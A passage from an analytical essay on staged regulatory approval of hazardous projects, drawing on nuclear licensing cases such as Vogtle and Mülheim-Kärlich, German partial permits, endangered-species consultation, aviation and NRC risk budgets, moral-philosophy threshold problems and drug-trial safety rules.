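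The breeder programme might still have counted as a proposal, since the Commission had published a ten-volume plan for it. But under *Kleppe* an agency can approve one mine after another without a regional assessment, as long as it never adopts a regional plan. This is a sensible limit on judges, who would otherwise have to guess what an agency intends, but it does little about Kahn's problem, which arises when nobody intends the combined result of separate decisions.

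The Court narrowed the duty again in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry oil out of a basin in Utah, and the appeal court wanted it to say more about the extra drilling at one end of the line and the refining at the other. The justices reversed without dissent. The Court held that the board did not have to assess projects separate in time or place from the railway, and that courts should defer substantially to an agency's choice of how far its assessment extends. The board had no power over drilling or refining, which is a fair reason not to make it judge either, but it is unclear whether anyone else will assess the drilling, railway and refining together.

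A year earlier, the UK Supreme Court had reached the opposite conclusion in *Finch v Surrey County Council* (2024). The council had let a company expand an oil site after an assessment that counted greenhouse gases from running the wells but not from burning the oil. By three votes to two, the court held the permission unlawful. It reasoned that the emissions from burning the oil were effects of the project, even though they would occur elsewhere, because the oil was virtually certain to be burned and the emissions were easy to estimate. Lord Leggatt, for the majority, said materials such as steel were different because their eventual uses may be too uncertain to assess. His reasoning is a better guide for staged projects than a fixed boundary in time or place, because it bases the duty to look ahead on what people can predict.

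### One licence for building and running

Since 1989, the United States has offered a single licence to build and operate a nuclear plant, under rules called Part 52, that comes close to a whole-programme safety assessment. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviews the design before the main construction starts. The licence lists inspections and tests, with a standard for each, and the regulator must find that the plant meets those standards before the company loads fuel. This later review mainly checks that the company has built the approved plant, so the company is less likely to finish a reactor and then lose a dispute over its design.

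Units 3 and 4 at the Vogtle plant in Georgia are the only reactors completed under such a licence. The regulator issued it in 2012, and the units entered service in 2023 and 2024, years late and far over budget. During construction the company needed well over a hundred licence amendments. One of the first concerned steel reinforcing bars in the foundation that did not match the approved design, and the builders could not pour the concrete until the regulator agreed to the change.

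The number of amendments shows that a firm early judgement can take a lot of effort to keep up to date, but not how much of the delay the rules caused. The main contractor went bankrupt in 2017, and much of the detailed engineering was unfinished when work began. Some amendments dealt with details that had little bearing on safety and perhaps never belonged in the licence. The process was also useful because the company had to compare each change it submitted with an approved design for the whole plant.

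## A provisional judgement on the whole at every gate

An authority can more easily update an early judgement on a whole project if nobody treats it as final. Under the middle position, the authority approves a stage only if that stage meets the full standard, a preliminary look at the whole project finds no obstacle the company could not overcome, and going ahead with the stage would not prevent a later refusal.

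At the build gate for the bleach plant, the company would submit finished drawings of the buildings and rough plans for the rest. The authority would assess the buildings to its full, final standard. It would then ask whether a plant of roughly this size, with roughly this much chlorine and the trains to supply it, could meet the operating standard so close to houses. If no safeguard could make the site acceptable, it would refuse before construction began. The condition about later refusal is harder to apply, because people can disagree about when refusal goes from painful to impossible.

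Finding 22, on the Lake Erie reactor, was an early judgement of this kind. Germany applies a version of the rule to ordinary industrial plants.

### Germany's partial permits

Section 8 of the Federal Immission Control Act, Germany's main law on industrial pollution, lets a company build or run part of a plant before it has permission for the rest. According to gesetze.legal's *§ 8 BImSchG Teilgenehmigung*, an authority "should" grant a partial permit if the applicant has a legitimate interest in dividing the procedure, the part meets all the requirements for a permit, and a preliminary assessment shows that building and running the whole plant faces no obstacles that are insurmountable from the outset.

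In February 2026, LAI, a joint working group of the federal and state governments, explained how authorities are to apply these conditions (*Vollzugshinweise Verfahrensbeschleunigung durch Teilgenehmigung und vorzeitigen Beginn*). The word "should" means that authorities must normally grant the permit. They have a choice only in unusual cases, such as when a company has split its project into so many permits that the neighbours can no longer defend themselves fairly in court.

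A legitimate interest is easy to show, and a clear saving of time or money can be enough. The authority must strictly check the part itself, and that check must be final rather than provisional. Once the authority has approved the part, it does not examine the part again at later gates unless the company changes it.

The higher administrative court of North Rhine-Westphalia requires it to be sufficiently likely that the whole plant can get its permit, and LAI follows the court. The court rejected a literal reading of the condition on the whole plant, which would stop only plainly hopeless projects. The authority may not set any question aside, and it may not grant even the partial permit unless it can answer every question favourably. If authorities follow this rule, they are less likely to leave a risk uncounted at the first gate.

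LAI gives the example of a waste incinerator with one permit for the buildings and another for the machinery and operation. Before the first permit, the applicant must describe the plant's capacity, its noise, smells and air pollution, the effect on the surroundings and the main processes. It must also settle how it will clean the flue gas and what emission levels it will achieve, though it can choose the manufacturer and finalise the process diagram later. In general, applicants must state emissions to air and water on worst-case assumptions and supply an outline safety report. For other hazards too, it seems sensible to make a company commit early to how well a safeguard will perform but let it choose the supplier later.

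The Federal Administrative Court applied the test in January 2024, in a judgment reproduced in Landesanwaltschaft Bayern's *Immissionsschutzrechtliche Teilgenehmigung für eine Konverteranlage* (2024). An environmental group had challenged a permit to level about six hectares of farmland and build an access road at Bergrheinfeld in Bavaria. The site was for a converter station that would connect a long-distance power cable to the local grid. The group argued that nobody could make a preliminary judgement on a station whose design was unfinished.

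The court disagreed. It required more than a cursory check, but accepted an outline of the station if the authority could judge from it whether the whole was likely to get a permit. The detail needed depended on the step. Rough information was enough for levelling a field, which did not depend on the station's final design, but a permit for foundations might have needed more. The preliminary judgement therefore has to become more detailed as the company commits to a particular design. This is probably the best feature of the German approach, because it matches the effort of looking ahead to the harm a mistake could do.

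The case also shows that a provisional overall judgement can be narrow, because it covers only what the authority has defined as the project. European and German law require an environmental impact assessment for certain listed kinds of project. The underground cable was on the German list, but converter stations were not, and the court refused to count the two together because they were projects of different kinds. The group complained that a single procedure would have assessed the station's risks better, but the court answered that the law let the developer choose separate procedures.

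Section 8 does not require that refusal remain possible, and a partial permit can authorise a finished building. Germany does impose that requirement under section 8a, which lets a company start work before it has any permit. Approval must be more likely than not, and the company must promise to pay for any damage and restore the site if the authority refuses. LAI points out that the works therefore have to be reversible. The more construction the authority allows, the better founded its forecast of approval has to be.

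Since July 2024, a company altering a plant, or building one on an existing industrial site, can ask the authority to skip the forecast and consider only the effects of the early works. Germany has moved towards stage-only assessment for these projects. This is reasonable if the company can restore the site to its previous state, but the authority may not learn that the project is hopeless until the company has paid for the work.

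### A reactor shut down by its first permit

A court shut down a working nuclear plant at Mülheim-Kärlich, near Koblenz, because of a permit issued more than 13 years earlier. The Atomic Energy Act governs German reactors, but its test for the whole plant is similar to the one in section 8, and the Federal Administrative Court cited its own nuclear rulings when it explained that section in 2024.

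The state of Rhineland-Palatinate granted the first partial permit for the Mülheim-Kärlich reactor on 9 January 1975. The eighth, which covered operation, was dated 24 February 1986, according to the list of permits in the decommissioning licence, Ministerium für Umwelt und Forsten Rheinland-Pfalz's *Genehmigung nach § 7 Abs. 3 des Atomgesetzes* (2004). On 9 September 1988 the Federal Administrative Court declared the first permit unlawful, and the reactor stopped and never ran again. Hüser (1990), in *AKW Mülheim-Kärlich*, a parliamentary question by a Green member, gives the same two dates.

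Accounts of the ruling generally trace the error to the provisional overall judgement. Because of the ground beneath the site, the builders moved the reactor building about 70 metres and changed the plant's layout. The state allowed this through release notices, which are simpler decisions than permits, without properly judging the whole plant again. The reactor they built therefore differed from the one the state had judged in its first permit. The Ministerium für Umwelt und Forsten Rheinland-Pfalz lists nine release notices between June 1975 and November 1977.

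Earthquake risk, which people often give as the reason for the annulment, was closely connected to it because the builders had moved the reactor on account of the ground. But it was more clearly the reason for a later defeat. The owner, RWE, tried for years to restart the plant. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the court refused RWE's final appeal nearly ten years after the shutdown because the earthquake risk had still not been adequately resolved. The plant had been in commercial operation for less than a year. RWE expected to lose about DM 11.5 billion, including about DM 7 billion in construction costs.

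The case is good evidence that a provisional judgement can have legal force. Without one, the state could have argued that each of its later permits was sound and that the first concerned only some early building work. But the case gives little reason to expect the authority to enforce the rule without a court. The state issued eight permits and refused none, and a court stopped the plant only after nearly all the money had been spent.

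It also suggests extending the rule so that the authority repeats the overall judgement whenever a design change matters to safety, even if no gate is due. Today LAI expects each application for a partial permit to build on the last one and recommends marking the changes, with additions in colour and deletions struck through. Those markings would make it easy to notice that a building had moved 70 metres, but only if the change appeared in a permit application.

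### The American rule on incremental steps

The US Endangered Species Act includes the condition that section 8 lacks. It requires federal agencies to ensure that nothing they do or authorise is likely to jeopardise a protected species or destroy its critical habitat. If a project might do either, the agency consults one of two federal wildlife services, which replies with a *biological opinion*.

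Some statutes, such as the one on offshore oil, divide a project into steps with a decision at each. For these, Regulation 402.14(k) lets the agency ask for an opinion on a single step, which must include the service's views on the entire action. The agency may then go ahead with that step if it meets five conditions:

1. The opinion does not conclude that the step would violate the Act's ban on jeopardising species or destroying critical habitat.
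2. The agency continues to consult on the entire action and obtains further opinions for later steps as required.
3. The agency keeps gathering enough data for a final opinion on the entire action.
4. The step does not break the Act's separate rule against irreversible or irretrievable commitments of resources.
5. There is a reasonable likelihood that the entire action will not violate the ban.

The likelihood required for the entire action resembles Germany's "sufficiently likely" standard. The duty to gather data is a useful addition because it prevents an agency from putting off a hard question at one gate and reaching the next knowing no more.

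The Act forbids irreversible commitments only if they would foreclose reasonable and prudent alternatives that comply with the ban. A company may spend and lose a large sum, provided the government could still choose another way of doing the project. The rule addresses the problem in the earlier example of the reactors and the geothermal wells, where officials had no alternative because nobody had developed the wells. But it doesn't address an official's reluctance to waste a finished plant, since the alternatives may still formally exist.

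Agencies can't always take this route. In *Conner v. Burford* (1988), the Forest Service and another agency had sold oil and gas leases in two Montana national forests where grizzly bears live. The Fish and Wildlife Service said it knew too little about later drilling to assess it, and proposed to give its opinion in stages. A federal appeal court held that missing information did not by itself justify looking at only the first step. The opinion had to cover everything from leasing to production and abandonment, using the best information available. The law on these leases did not divide the work into steps in the way the offshore law does.

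### What belongs to the principal decision

The European Court of Justice dealt with the timing of assessments in *Wells* (2004). An English quarry received permission in 1947 and then lay unused for many years. Delena Wells bought a house beside it in 1984. In the 1990s the owners wanted to restart work, but a new law required the authorities to set modern conditions first. The authorities did this in two decisions, in 1997 and 1999, without considering whether the quarry needed an environmental impact assessment, although the site was ecologically very sensitive.

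The court held that setting the new conditions amounted to a fresh consent, because the owners could not work the quarry without them. It also held that when consent is given in stages, and a later decision only carries out the principal one within limits already set, the authority must identify and assess the project's effects at the principal decision. It may leave an effect until later only if nobody could identify it earlier.

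For the bleach plant, this would mean assessing at the build gate the danger from a full stock of chlorine, assuming that permission to build settles the size and location of the tanks. Assessing a fault in one particular valve could wait until a later gate. *Wells* is stricter than the German and American rules about when the work must be done, since a developer can't postpone a question merely because answering it now would be inconvenient. It is less strict about the outcome, because European assessment law requires the authority to examine the effects and take them into account but does not generally require it to refuse a harmful project.

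An authority may have to assess an effect at a later stage even if somebody could have identified it earlier but nobody did. The court established this in 2006, in two cases about British planning permission, one of them over a leisure complex at Crystal Palace in London. British rules allowed an assessment only at the outline stage, before the developer had settled the details. The court held that the authority must also assess the project at the later stage if it becomes apparent then that significant effects are likely. By that time, however, the developer already has an outline permission to defend.

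### How much a provisional finding is worth

The finding is much weaker than a finding of safety, because a project that is "sufficiently likely" to get a permit may still have a considerable chance of being too dangerous to approve. If five questions are open, and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of a good answer, the chance that all five turn out well is 59 per cent. An official who takes the questions one at a time could find nothing insurmountable and approve the first stage. The authority ought to judge the likelihood for the project as a whole.

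This weakness is tolerable if the provisional finding is only meant to keep out bad projects early, and a later gate provides the safety. But then some projects should be refused at later gates. If provisional findings are right about 80 per cent of the time, roughly one in five projects that start should later be refused or substantially changed. If almost none are, either the early judgements are far stricter than their wording suggests, or the later gates are letting through projects that should be refused or changed. A count of projects refused or substantially changed after their first partial permit would help to show which.

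The burden of proof also matters. Section 8 places it on the applicant, who must supply enough information for a favourable judgement on every question. But once the authority has granted the permit, an objector carries much of the burden. In the Bergrheinfeld case, the group complained about the station's electromagnetic fields. The applicant had said that it could supply a study only with its second application, because no manufacturer had yet produced a final design, and that the manufacturer would have to keep within the legal limits. According to the judgment published by the Landesanwaltschaft Bayern, the court dismissed the complaint as inadequately argued because the group had done little more than repeat the applicant's own statements. It is hard to see what else the group could easily have said before there was a final design.

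The American rule sets a different burden of proof for a single step than for the entire action. A step passes if the opinion "does not conclude" that it would break the ban, which gives the agency some benefit of the doubt. For the entire action, someone must find that compliance is reasonably likely. Both versions are more demanding than Robert Seamans's policy for the breeder programme, which put the burden of proof on its critics.

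A provisional finding can also become a commitment, which is partly the intention in Germany. According to LAI, the preliminary judgement behind a partial permit binds the authority, whereas the forecast behind an early start does not. A company that has built half a plant relying on that judgement can therefore expect some consistency. Under the Act, the binding effect ends if the facts or the law change, or if detailed checks for later permits lead to a different assessment. The authority has in effect promised only not to change its mind on the same evidence, which seems fair to both sides. American law gives reactor builders less assurance, since the Supreme Court held in 1961 that a construction permit carried no promise of an operating licence.

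Procedure, more than law, may make the provisional finding hard to change. In Germany, the public consultation on the first permit covers the expected effects of the whole plant. The authority can skip consultation on a later permit if it expects no additional or different harm, and any required environmental impact assessment works in much the same way. This avoids repeating the same arguments, but an overoptimistic first forecast both lets the project start and makes a later consultation less likely. An authority could reduce the danger by publishing the assumptions behind its forecast and checking each of them again at the next gate.

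When new facts overturn the judgement, the authority usually has the power to act. Even after granting a full nuclear licence, a German authority can impose new safety obligations. It must revoke the licence if the plant poses a considerable danger that cannot be removed within a reasonable time, according to the federal environment ministry's *Report by the Government of the Federal Republic of Germany* (BMUKN, 2025). It is less clear who pays. *Wells* requires national authorities to put right a missing assessment, for instance by suspending or revoking the consent, but leaves open compensating the neighbour instead if she agrees.

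At Mülheim-Kärlich, the argument was about compensating RWE. While the company was still hoping for a new first permit, Modern Power Systems reported that the state might have to compensate it if it refused one. The dispute ended in 2000, when the federal government and the utilities agreed to phase out nuclear power. RWE gave up its application and its claim for damages, and in return it could generate 107.25 terawatt-hours at other plants, a figure Nuclear Engineering International also gives. That was about ten years of Mülheim-Kärlich's output at full power, so much of the compensation for the state's mistake took the form of extra running time for other reactors.

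## Whether acceptable stages add up to an acceptable whole

German authorities consider the finished plant before they grant the first partial permit. This would be unnecessary if acceptable stages always made an acceptable project. Whether they do depends partly on how the risks add up and partly on who bears them.

### Adding up the stages

Suppose a project has n stages, with a chance p₁ of a serious accident in stage 1, p₂ in stage 2, and so on. If the risks are independent, so that the outcome of one stage tells nobody anything about the others, the chance of getting through the first two stages safely is (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). Multiplying in the same way for every stage gives the chance of finishing without an accident. The total risk is the rest:

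total risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

If an authority refuses any stage with more than a 1 per cent chance of a serious accident, a company can get five stages approved at 0.9 per cent each. The chance of completing all five without a serious accident is 0.991⁵, or about 95.6 per cent, so the total risk is about 4.4 per cent. This may be fine if the authority would accept 4.4 per cent for the whole project. If it wants to keep the total to 2 per cent, it must hold each stage to about 0.4 per cent, and it can't work out that figure without knowing how many stages there will be. A limit per stage also gives companies a reason to split projects, since a stage with a risk of 1.8 per cent fails but the same work passes as two stages of 0.9 per cent.

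Real stages are often not independent. Suppose all the accidents come from one hidden flaw in the steel, and any plant that has it will leak in the first stage. The total risk is then 0.9 per cent, because a plant that survives the first stage is sound. If no plant would have an accident in more than one stage, the total is the sum of the stage risks, 4.5 per cent. However the stages are connected, the total lies between the largest single-stage risk and the sum, so adding up the risks may overstate the total but won't understate it.

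Adding up the risks of the stages works only if the figure for each stage is right. The company might fit cheap valves during construction that triple the chance of a leak during operation. If the operating figure assumes good valves, the sum will be too low.

The 4.4 per cent also assumes that the project runs to the end, and many projects don't. Suppose half of them stop at each later gate for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a lack of money. About half then reach the second stage, a quarter the third and one in 16 the fifth. Seen from the start, the risk is roughly

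0.9 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + 1/16) ≈ 1.7 per cent.

Both figures are right. If 1,000 companies start projects like this, they will have about 17 accidents between them, so the expected risk of letting a project start is 1.7 per cent. The risk if the company carries the project through is 4.4 per cent, and the authority needs that figure to decide whether the complete project would be acceptable. It also matters more to people living beside a plant whose owner is determined to finish. The lower figure depends on cancellations that the authority doesn't control, and it would rise if money became easier to find.

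It also falls only slowly as the project advances. At the second gate the remaining risk, calculated the same way, is still about 1.7 per cent, and at the later gates it is 1.6, 1.3 and 0.9 per cent. An authority that limited the remaining risk at each gate to 2 per cent would approve all five stages, and its calculation would be accurate each time. But a company that completed all five stages would have run a risk of 4.4 per cent.

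### Looking only ahead

When an authority weighs harm against benefit, looking only ahead can also reverse the verdict. Suppose a project has five stages, each with an expected harm of 30, and brings a benefit of 100 only once it is finished. The total expected harm is 150, so the project should not start.

| Gate before stage | Harm already done | Harm still to come | Counting only the next stage | Counting everything that remains |
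|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 150 | approve (100 − 30) | refuse (100 − 150) |
| 2 | 30 | 120 | approve (100 − 30) | refuse (100 − 120) |
| 3 | 60 | 90 | approve (100 − 30) | approve (100 − 90) |
| 4 | 90 | 60 | approve (100 − 30) | approve (100 − 60) |
| 5 | 120 | 30 | approve (100 − 30) | approve (100 − 30) |

An authority that counts only the next stage mistakenly weighs the full benefit against a fifth of the harm at each of the five stages. If it credited each stage with a fifth of the benefit, it would weigh a benefit of 20 against a harm of 30 and refuse the first stage. But it can only work out a fair share if it knows about the other stages.

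An authority that counts everything still to come makes no mistake, and neither did the officials in the earlier example who approved the reactors because nobody had developed the wells. By the third gate the project has done irreversible harm of 60. Stopping there leaves the public 60 worse off, while finishing leaves it 50 worse off, so the authority should approve. The stopping rule of Roberts and Weitzman is also based only on what is still to come.

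This authority would have refused at either of the first two gates if it had been in charge and had known the figures. A different body may have approved the early stages, or the authority may have made an honest error. If it first believed that each stage would do harm of 18, it would have expected 90 in all and approved the project. If it learned the true figure only after the second stage, it would expect another 90 from the remaining stages and approve again.

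One solution is a rule that counts past harm against the project, so that the authority refuses at the third gate anyway. A risk budget works this way, because risk that a company has already taken uses up part of its allowance. In this example, refusing leaves the public 10 worse off than finishing would. But a company that expected such a refusal would be less willing to begin a project it had not properly examined. It is hard to say how often this deterrent effect would justify the loss.

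### Acts that are allowed singly and forbidden together

Moral philosophers have debated much the same problem. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, used it against theories that forbid certain acts whatever the consequences. Tarsney describes their example in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*. Two skiers are heading down a mountain on different paths, and each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people unless a marksman shoots him. The marksman believes he ought to kill someone who is deliberately attacking others, but must never kill an innocent person who endangers them by accident. He can't tell whether either skier is acting deliberately.

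The natural rule is a threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that he may shoot a skier if the chance that the skier is innocent is below 10 per cent, and that this chance is 9 per cent for each of the two skiers. Considered separately, he may shoot either one. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 17 per cent, so he may not shoot both.

Huemer (2010) shows in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* that the difficulty is hard to avoid. A theory that forbids every act with any chance of being wrong rules out nearly everything, while one that forbids only acts that are certain to be wrong rules out almost nothing. With any threshold in between, the theory allows some pairs of acts individually but forbids them together. Huemer would give up absolute prohibitions and count a 9 per cent chance of a wrong as 9 per cent of that wrong. Then, if two independent acts each do more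 good than expected harm, the pair does too.

His solution helps to show where staged approval goes wrong. An authority that applies a risk ceiling to each stage can approve every part of a project that is bad as a whole. This can't happen if the authority weighs each stage's expected harm against that stage's own benefit, as long as the stages don't affect each other. Much safety regulation uses ceilings, and for good reason, because the people at risk are often not the people who benefit. Weighing each stage separately is seldom possible anyway, because an unfinished project, such as a half-built bleach plant, usually produces no benefit.

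Huemer attributes another answer to Patrick Hawley, which is to apply the threshold to the whole sequence of acts, in effect setting a risk budget. Huemer objects that this would rule out criminal courts. Even if juries convicted only when the chance of innocence was a thousandth of the threshold, a country holding millions of trials would almost certainly punish somebody innocent. If jurors counted only their own trials, a juror who had already convicted a defendant with a 4 per cent chance of innocence would need stronger proof next time. Tarsney likewise finds it implausible to forbid one person a risk that another may take merely because the first has used up more of her "moral risk budget".

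These are good objections for juries, but they seem weaker for a plant. Each trial has a different defendant, while the same neighbours live beside the plant through every stage. This difference matters to the defence of the threshold that Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) give in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith*. They argue that the threshold avoids the paradox if the prohibition rests on something about each individual, such as what that person is entitled to object to. Each skier can object to his own 9 per cent risk of being wrongly shot, but no one can object to a 17 per cent risk because no one faces it.

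Huemer points out that this defence fails when both acts endanger the same person. Such cases are normal in a staged project, though he treats them as fairly rare. If an accident at any stage would reach the house next door, the people in it face the whole 4.4 per cent risk and can object to that total. The best defence of judging risky acts separately therefore supports adding up the risks of a single plant's stages.

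The authority needs a limit on the total harm it expects as well as a limit on the risk to each person. In another of Huemer's examples, a soldier can end a just war either by shooting one man, who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being an innocent civilian, or by firing a nuclear missile at one of ten cities, chosen at random. Each city has a million civilians, who each face a risk of only 10 per cent, so a limit of 10 per cent per person would allow the missile and forbid the shot. An authority that limited only the risk to each person could make a similar mistake. If the company sent its chlorine trains through a different town in each stage, the risk to each resident would be lower, but a crash would be just as likely.

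Tarsney's own solution is to judge each choice separately. On his view, a marksman who could shoot the skiers one at a time may also kill both with one bullet, because he is still making two choices. If his only option is a single bullet that kills both, he is making one choice and must not fire. Tarsney calls this conclusion "extremely counterintuitive" but thinks the alternatives for an absolutist are worse. In licensing, it would mean that an authority must refuse a plant under a single licence but may approve the same plant under five permits. The neighbours seem to have little reason to accept that. Tarsney also calculates that 1,000 separate acts, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of killing an innocent person, together have a 99.996 per cent chance of killing at least one.

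### Clinical trials

Statisticians deal with a similar problem when they check the results of a drug trial before it ends. If the drug does nothing, a single test at the usual 5 per cent level has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly finding an effect. Testing five times as the data build up, and stopping at the first positive result, raises that chance to about 14 per cent. It would be about 23 per cent if the tests were independent, but each test includes all the earlier data, so the errors overlap.

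The British statistician Stuart Pocock published a solution in 1977. For five equally spaced looks, the statisticians use a limit of about 1.6 per cent at each, which holds the overall false-positive rate to 5 per cent. Without the overlap, they would need a limit of about 1 per cent. They must decide the number and spacing of the looks in advance, which is awkward if a safety committee wants to meet early.

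Gordon Lan and David DeMets removed that requirement in 1983 with a method called *alpha spending* (alpha is the statisticians' name for the false-positive rate). The designers choose in advance how much of the 5 per cent they may have used by the time any given share of the data is in. Under a simple proportional rule, they may use 1 per cent by the time they have a fifth of the data and 2.5 per cent by the halfway point. If they look at those two points, that leaves 1.5 per cent for the second look, so they set the second limit to give a useless drug a 1.5 per cent chance of producing its first positive result there. Designers often use very little of the 5 per cent early on and keep most of it for the final analysis.

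A safety authority could borrow this idea by capping the total accident risk at 2 per cent and stating how much of that the company may use before the tanks are full, before the plant reaches full output, and so on. The company would gain nothing by dividing a stage in two, and the authority wouldn't need to know the number of gates. But drug trials are an unusually easy case because the budget limits a rate of mistaken conclusions, which statisticians can calculate from the trial's design without knowing whether the drug works. Even then, the calculation fails if someone decides when to look at the data based on the results so far.

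### One in a billion

An aircraft maker has a different problem, because separate teams and suppliers design the parts and none of them can see the total risk. Regulators handle this by setting each part's share of the allowed risk in advance.

In *AMJ25.1309*, Europe's Joint Aviation Authorities explain how they derived a limit for each failure condition from a target for the whole aircraft. Serious accidents from operational and airframe causes had happened about once in every million flying hours, and failures of aircraft systems had caused about a tenth of them. It seemed reasonable to require that systems in new designs do no worse, which meant at most one serious accident from system failures in ten million hours. But nobody can tell whether a design meets that target until engineers have analysed all its systems together. The regulators therefore assumed, "arbitrarily", that an aircraft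 has about 100 possible failure conditions that would prevent it from continuing to fly and landing safely. They divided the target equally among these conditions, so each may occur at most once in a billion flying hours.

With this budget, a team working on the flight controls can check its own work without waiting for the team working on the electrical system. But the budget depends on the guess of 100 conditions. If a complicated new aircraft had 300 such conditions and each just met its limit, the total risk would be three times the target. The guess could also be too high. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the European Union's aviation regulator plans to use the same one-in-a-billion limit for electric air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas. If an air taxi had only 20 such conditions, the limit would be five times stricter than the original target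 requires.

The target is also a rate, so the number of accidents grows with use. If 1,000 aircraft of one type each flew 3,000 hours a year for 30 years and only just met the target, their systems would cause about nine serious accidents.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not rely on estimated probabilities alone. Its circular *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988) required designers to assume that any single failure could happen, however unlikely, and to make sure the aircraft could still fly and land safely. The FAA replaced the circular in 2024 but kept this requirement, which protects passengers if designers have badly underestimated the chance of a failure.

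### Twelve very small changes

American nuclear plants use something closer to a running account. A company that wants to change an operating reactor, for instance by testing a pump less often, can support its request with an estimate of the effect on *core damage frequency*. This is the expected number of accidents per year that would damage the reactor's core. NRC's *RG 1.174, Rev. 3* gives the limits:

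| Increase in core damage frequency, per reactor per year | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in a million | Considers it without requiring a calculation of the plant's total |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | Considers it only if the company can reasonably show that the total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| Above 1 in 100,000 | Would not normally consider it |

The corresponding limits are ten times lower for accidents that release a large amount of radioactive material before people nearby can take shelter or leave.

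Suppose a company asks for twelve changes to a plant over several years, each adding 0.9 in a million per year to its core damage frequency. Each increase is below one in a million, so it counts as very small. Together they add 10.8 in a million, which is above 1 in 100,000, and the NRC would not normally consider a single request for an increase that large. If the plant's core damage frequency began at 2 in 100,000, the company could make 88 such changes before the total reached 1 in 10,000, and no single change would require it to calculate that total.

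The NRC is aware of the problem. In its guide, it tells decision-makers to "track and consider the cumulative effect" of changes, and to look for ways to reduce a plant's total risk if there are signs that it is well above 1 in 10,000. But tracking the total is weaker than limiting it. The wording also seems to have softened. In a draft that the NRC (1997) described to its commissioners, one of the guide's main principles was that increases in risk "and their cumulative effect" should be small. The current principle requires only that the increases be small and consistent with the agency's safety goals, and the cumulative effect appears further down, among the staff's expectations.

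The rules are firmer when a company submits several changes together. The company must compare their combined effect with the numerical limits and, if any change increases risk, estimate how much each one contributes. It may not offset an increase in risk from a fairly likely event, such as a burst tube in a steam generator, with a decrease from an unlikely one, such as an earthquake. If the company later alters part of the package, it must check whether the rest is still acceptable. A company that submits the same changes one at a time can avoid much of this work.

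Any rule that lets through small enough risks has this weakness. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that people who ignore possibilities below some level of probability seriously impair their ability to decide rationally. A simple fix would be to add up the increases in risk at each plant since a fixed date and require a full review whenever the total passed 1 in 100,000. This would add little work for the company, which already has to estimate the increase from each change. The authority would also have to stop the starting point from moving with each approval.

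### Risks that don't fit in a budget

A risk budget works only if someone can estimate the risks. The NRC describes three kinds of uncertainty in reactor estimates. Engineers may not know how often a pump fails, or they may disagree about how to model things like operators' behaviour in an emergency. They can partly deal with both by trying a range of values or comparing models. The third and worst kind is incompleteness, where the analysis leaves something out. The NRC admits that the size of a missing risk is difficult, perhaps impossible, to determine. It gives the example of an organisation's performance, because nobody can yet calculate how that affects the risk of an actual plant.

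When a company's risk analysis is incomplete, the NRC lets it extend the analysis, accept a stricter limit or argue that the missing part doesn't matter. A stricter limit makes sense when people know roughly what is missing, since otherwise they can't tell how much stricter to make it. A risk budget therefore does little about uncounted risk, and its precise total may make that risk harder to notice. Numerical risk limits for AI models have the same problem, and risk estimates for these models are much less developed than those for reactors.

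The estimates must also be comparable. Reactor engineers often study the main dangers in detail and save work by using deliberately pessimistic figures for the minor ones. This is reasonable when each danger is considered on its own, but if they add a realistic figure for burst pipes to a pessimistic one for fires, the total isn't a best estimate of the overall risk, and fires may look more important than they are. The bleach company would find it harder to calculate a total because chlorine leaks, train crashes and river pollution harm different people in different ways. The authority would first have to decide how much pollution is as bad as one injury.

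The FAA sets other requirements for some systems when it can't usefully estimate the probabilities involved. Its *System Design and Analysis* (2024) exempts certain escape equipment and emergency lighting from the usual probability rules, because too many things can lead to an evacuation for the FAA to work out how likely one is. It requires particular design features or reliability tests instead. The FAA takes a similar approach to some brake failures, whose frequency and consequences vary too much with the circumstances to analyse. The designer must ensure that no single failure more than doubles the aircraft's stopping distance.

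An authority that can't estimate the chance of a chlorine leak can likewise limit how much chlorine is on the site. Tonnage is a crude measure of danger, since a small stock in rusty tanks may be more dangerous than a large one in sound tanks, but an inspector can check it at every approval stage.

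## How much of the later risk can be known early

An authority can limit the chlorine on a site from the first day because chlorine's effects on people are well known. A company testing a new drug often doesn't know what harm to look for or how long it will take to appear, but it still goes ahead in stages. A few dozen people usually take the drug in the early trials (phases I and II), and hundreds or thousands more take it in phase III. A regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then decides whether the company may sell it. Companies have to record what happens to each patient, so these trials are good evidence of how much an early assessment can predict.

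### Evidence that companies may leave until later

Drug regulators in the European Union, Japan and the United States agree on common standards through ICH, originally the International Conference on Harmonisation. ICH's *Guidance on Nonclinical Safety Studies for the Conduct of Human Clinical Trials* (2009), usually cited as M3(R2), matches animal studies to the stages of human testing. As a rule, a company must first give the drug to two species, one of them not a rodent, for at least as long as the planned human trial. For trials longer than six months, six months in rodents and nine in the other species are enough.

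To sell a drug, a company usually needs animal studies that last longer than the treatment. For example, a medicine that people take for one to three months needs six months of animal data, according to EUPATI's *Non-clinical requirements before first-in-human studies*, a guide from a European education programme for patients.

Tests of whether a drug causes cancer usually come last. They take about two years in rats, and a company normally needs the results only when it applies to sell the drug, unless there is special cause for concern. Deferring the tests seems reasonable because most new drugs fail in trials, and testing them all at the start would use many animals on drugs that nobody will ever sell. People in early trials also take the drug only briefly, though they still run a small risk that nobody has measured.

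### What 1,500 patients can rule out

Another ICH guideline, E1, covers drugs taken for more than six months for diseases that are not life-threatening. ICH expected about 1,500 people to take such a drug before approval, including at least 100 who take it for a year. The final US version is FDA's *Guideline on the Extent of Population Exposure Required to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995), and the European Medicines Agency still lists E1 as current in *ICH E1 Population exposure*.

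Suppose none of them suffers a particular serious harm. If each person's chance of harm is p, the chance that n people all escape it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly look for the value of p at which this lucky result would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

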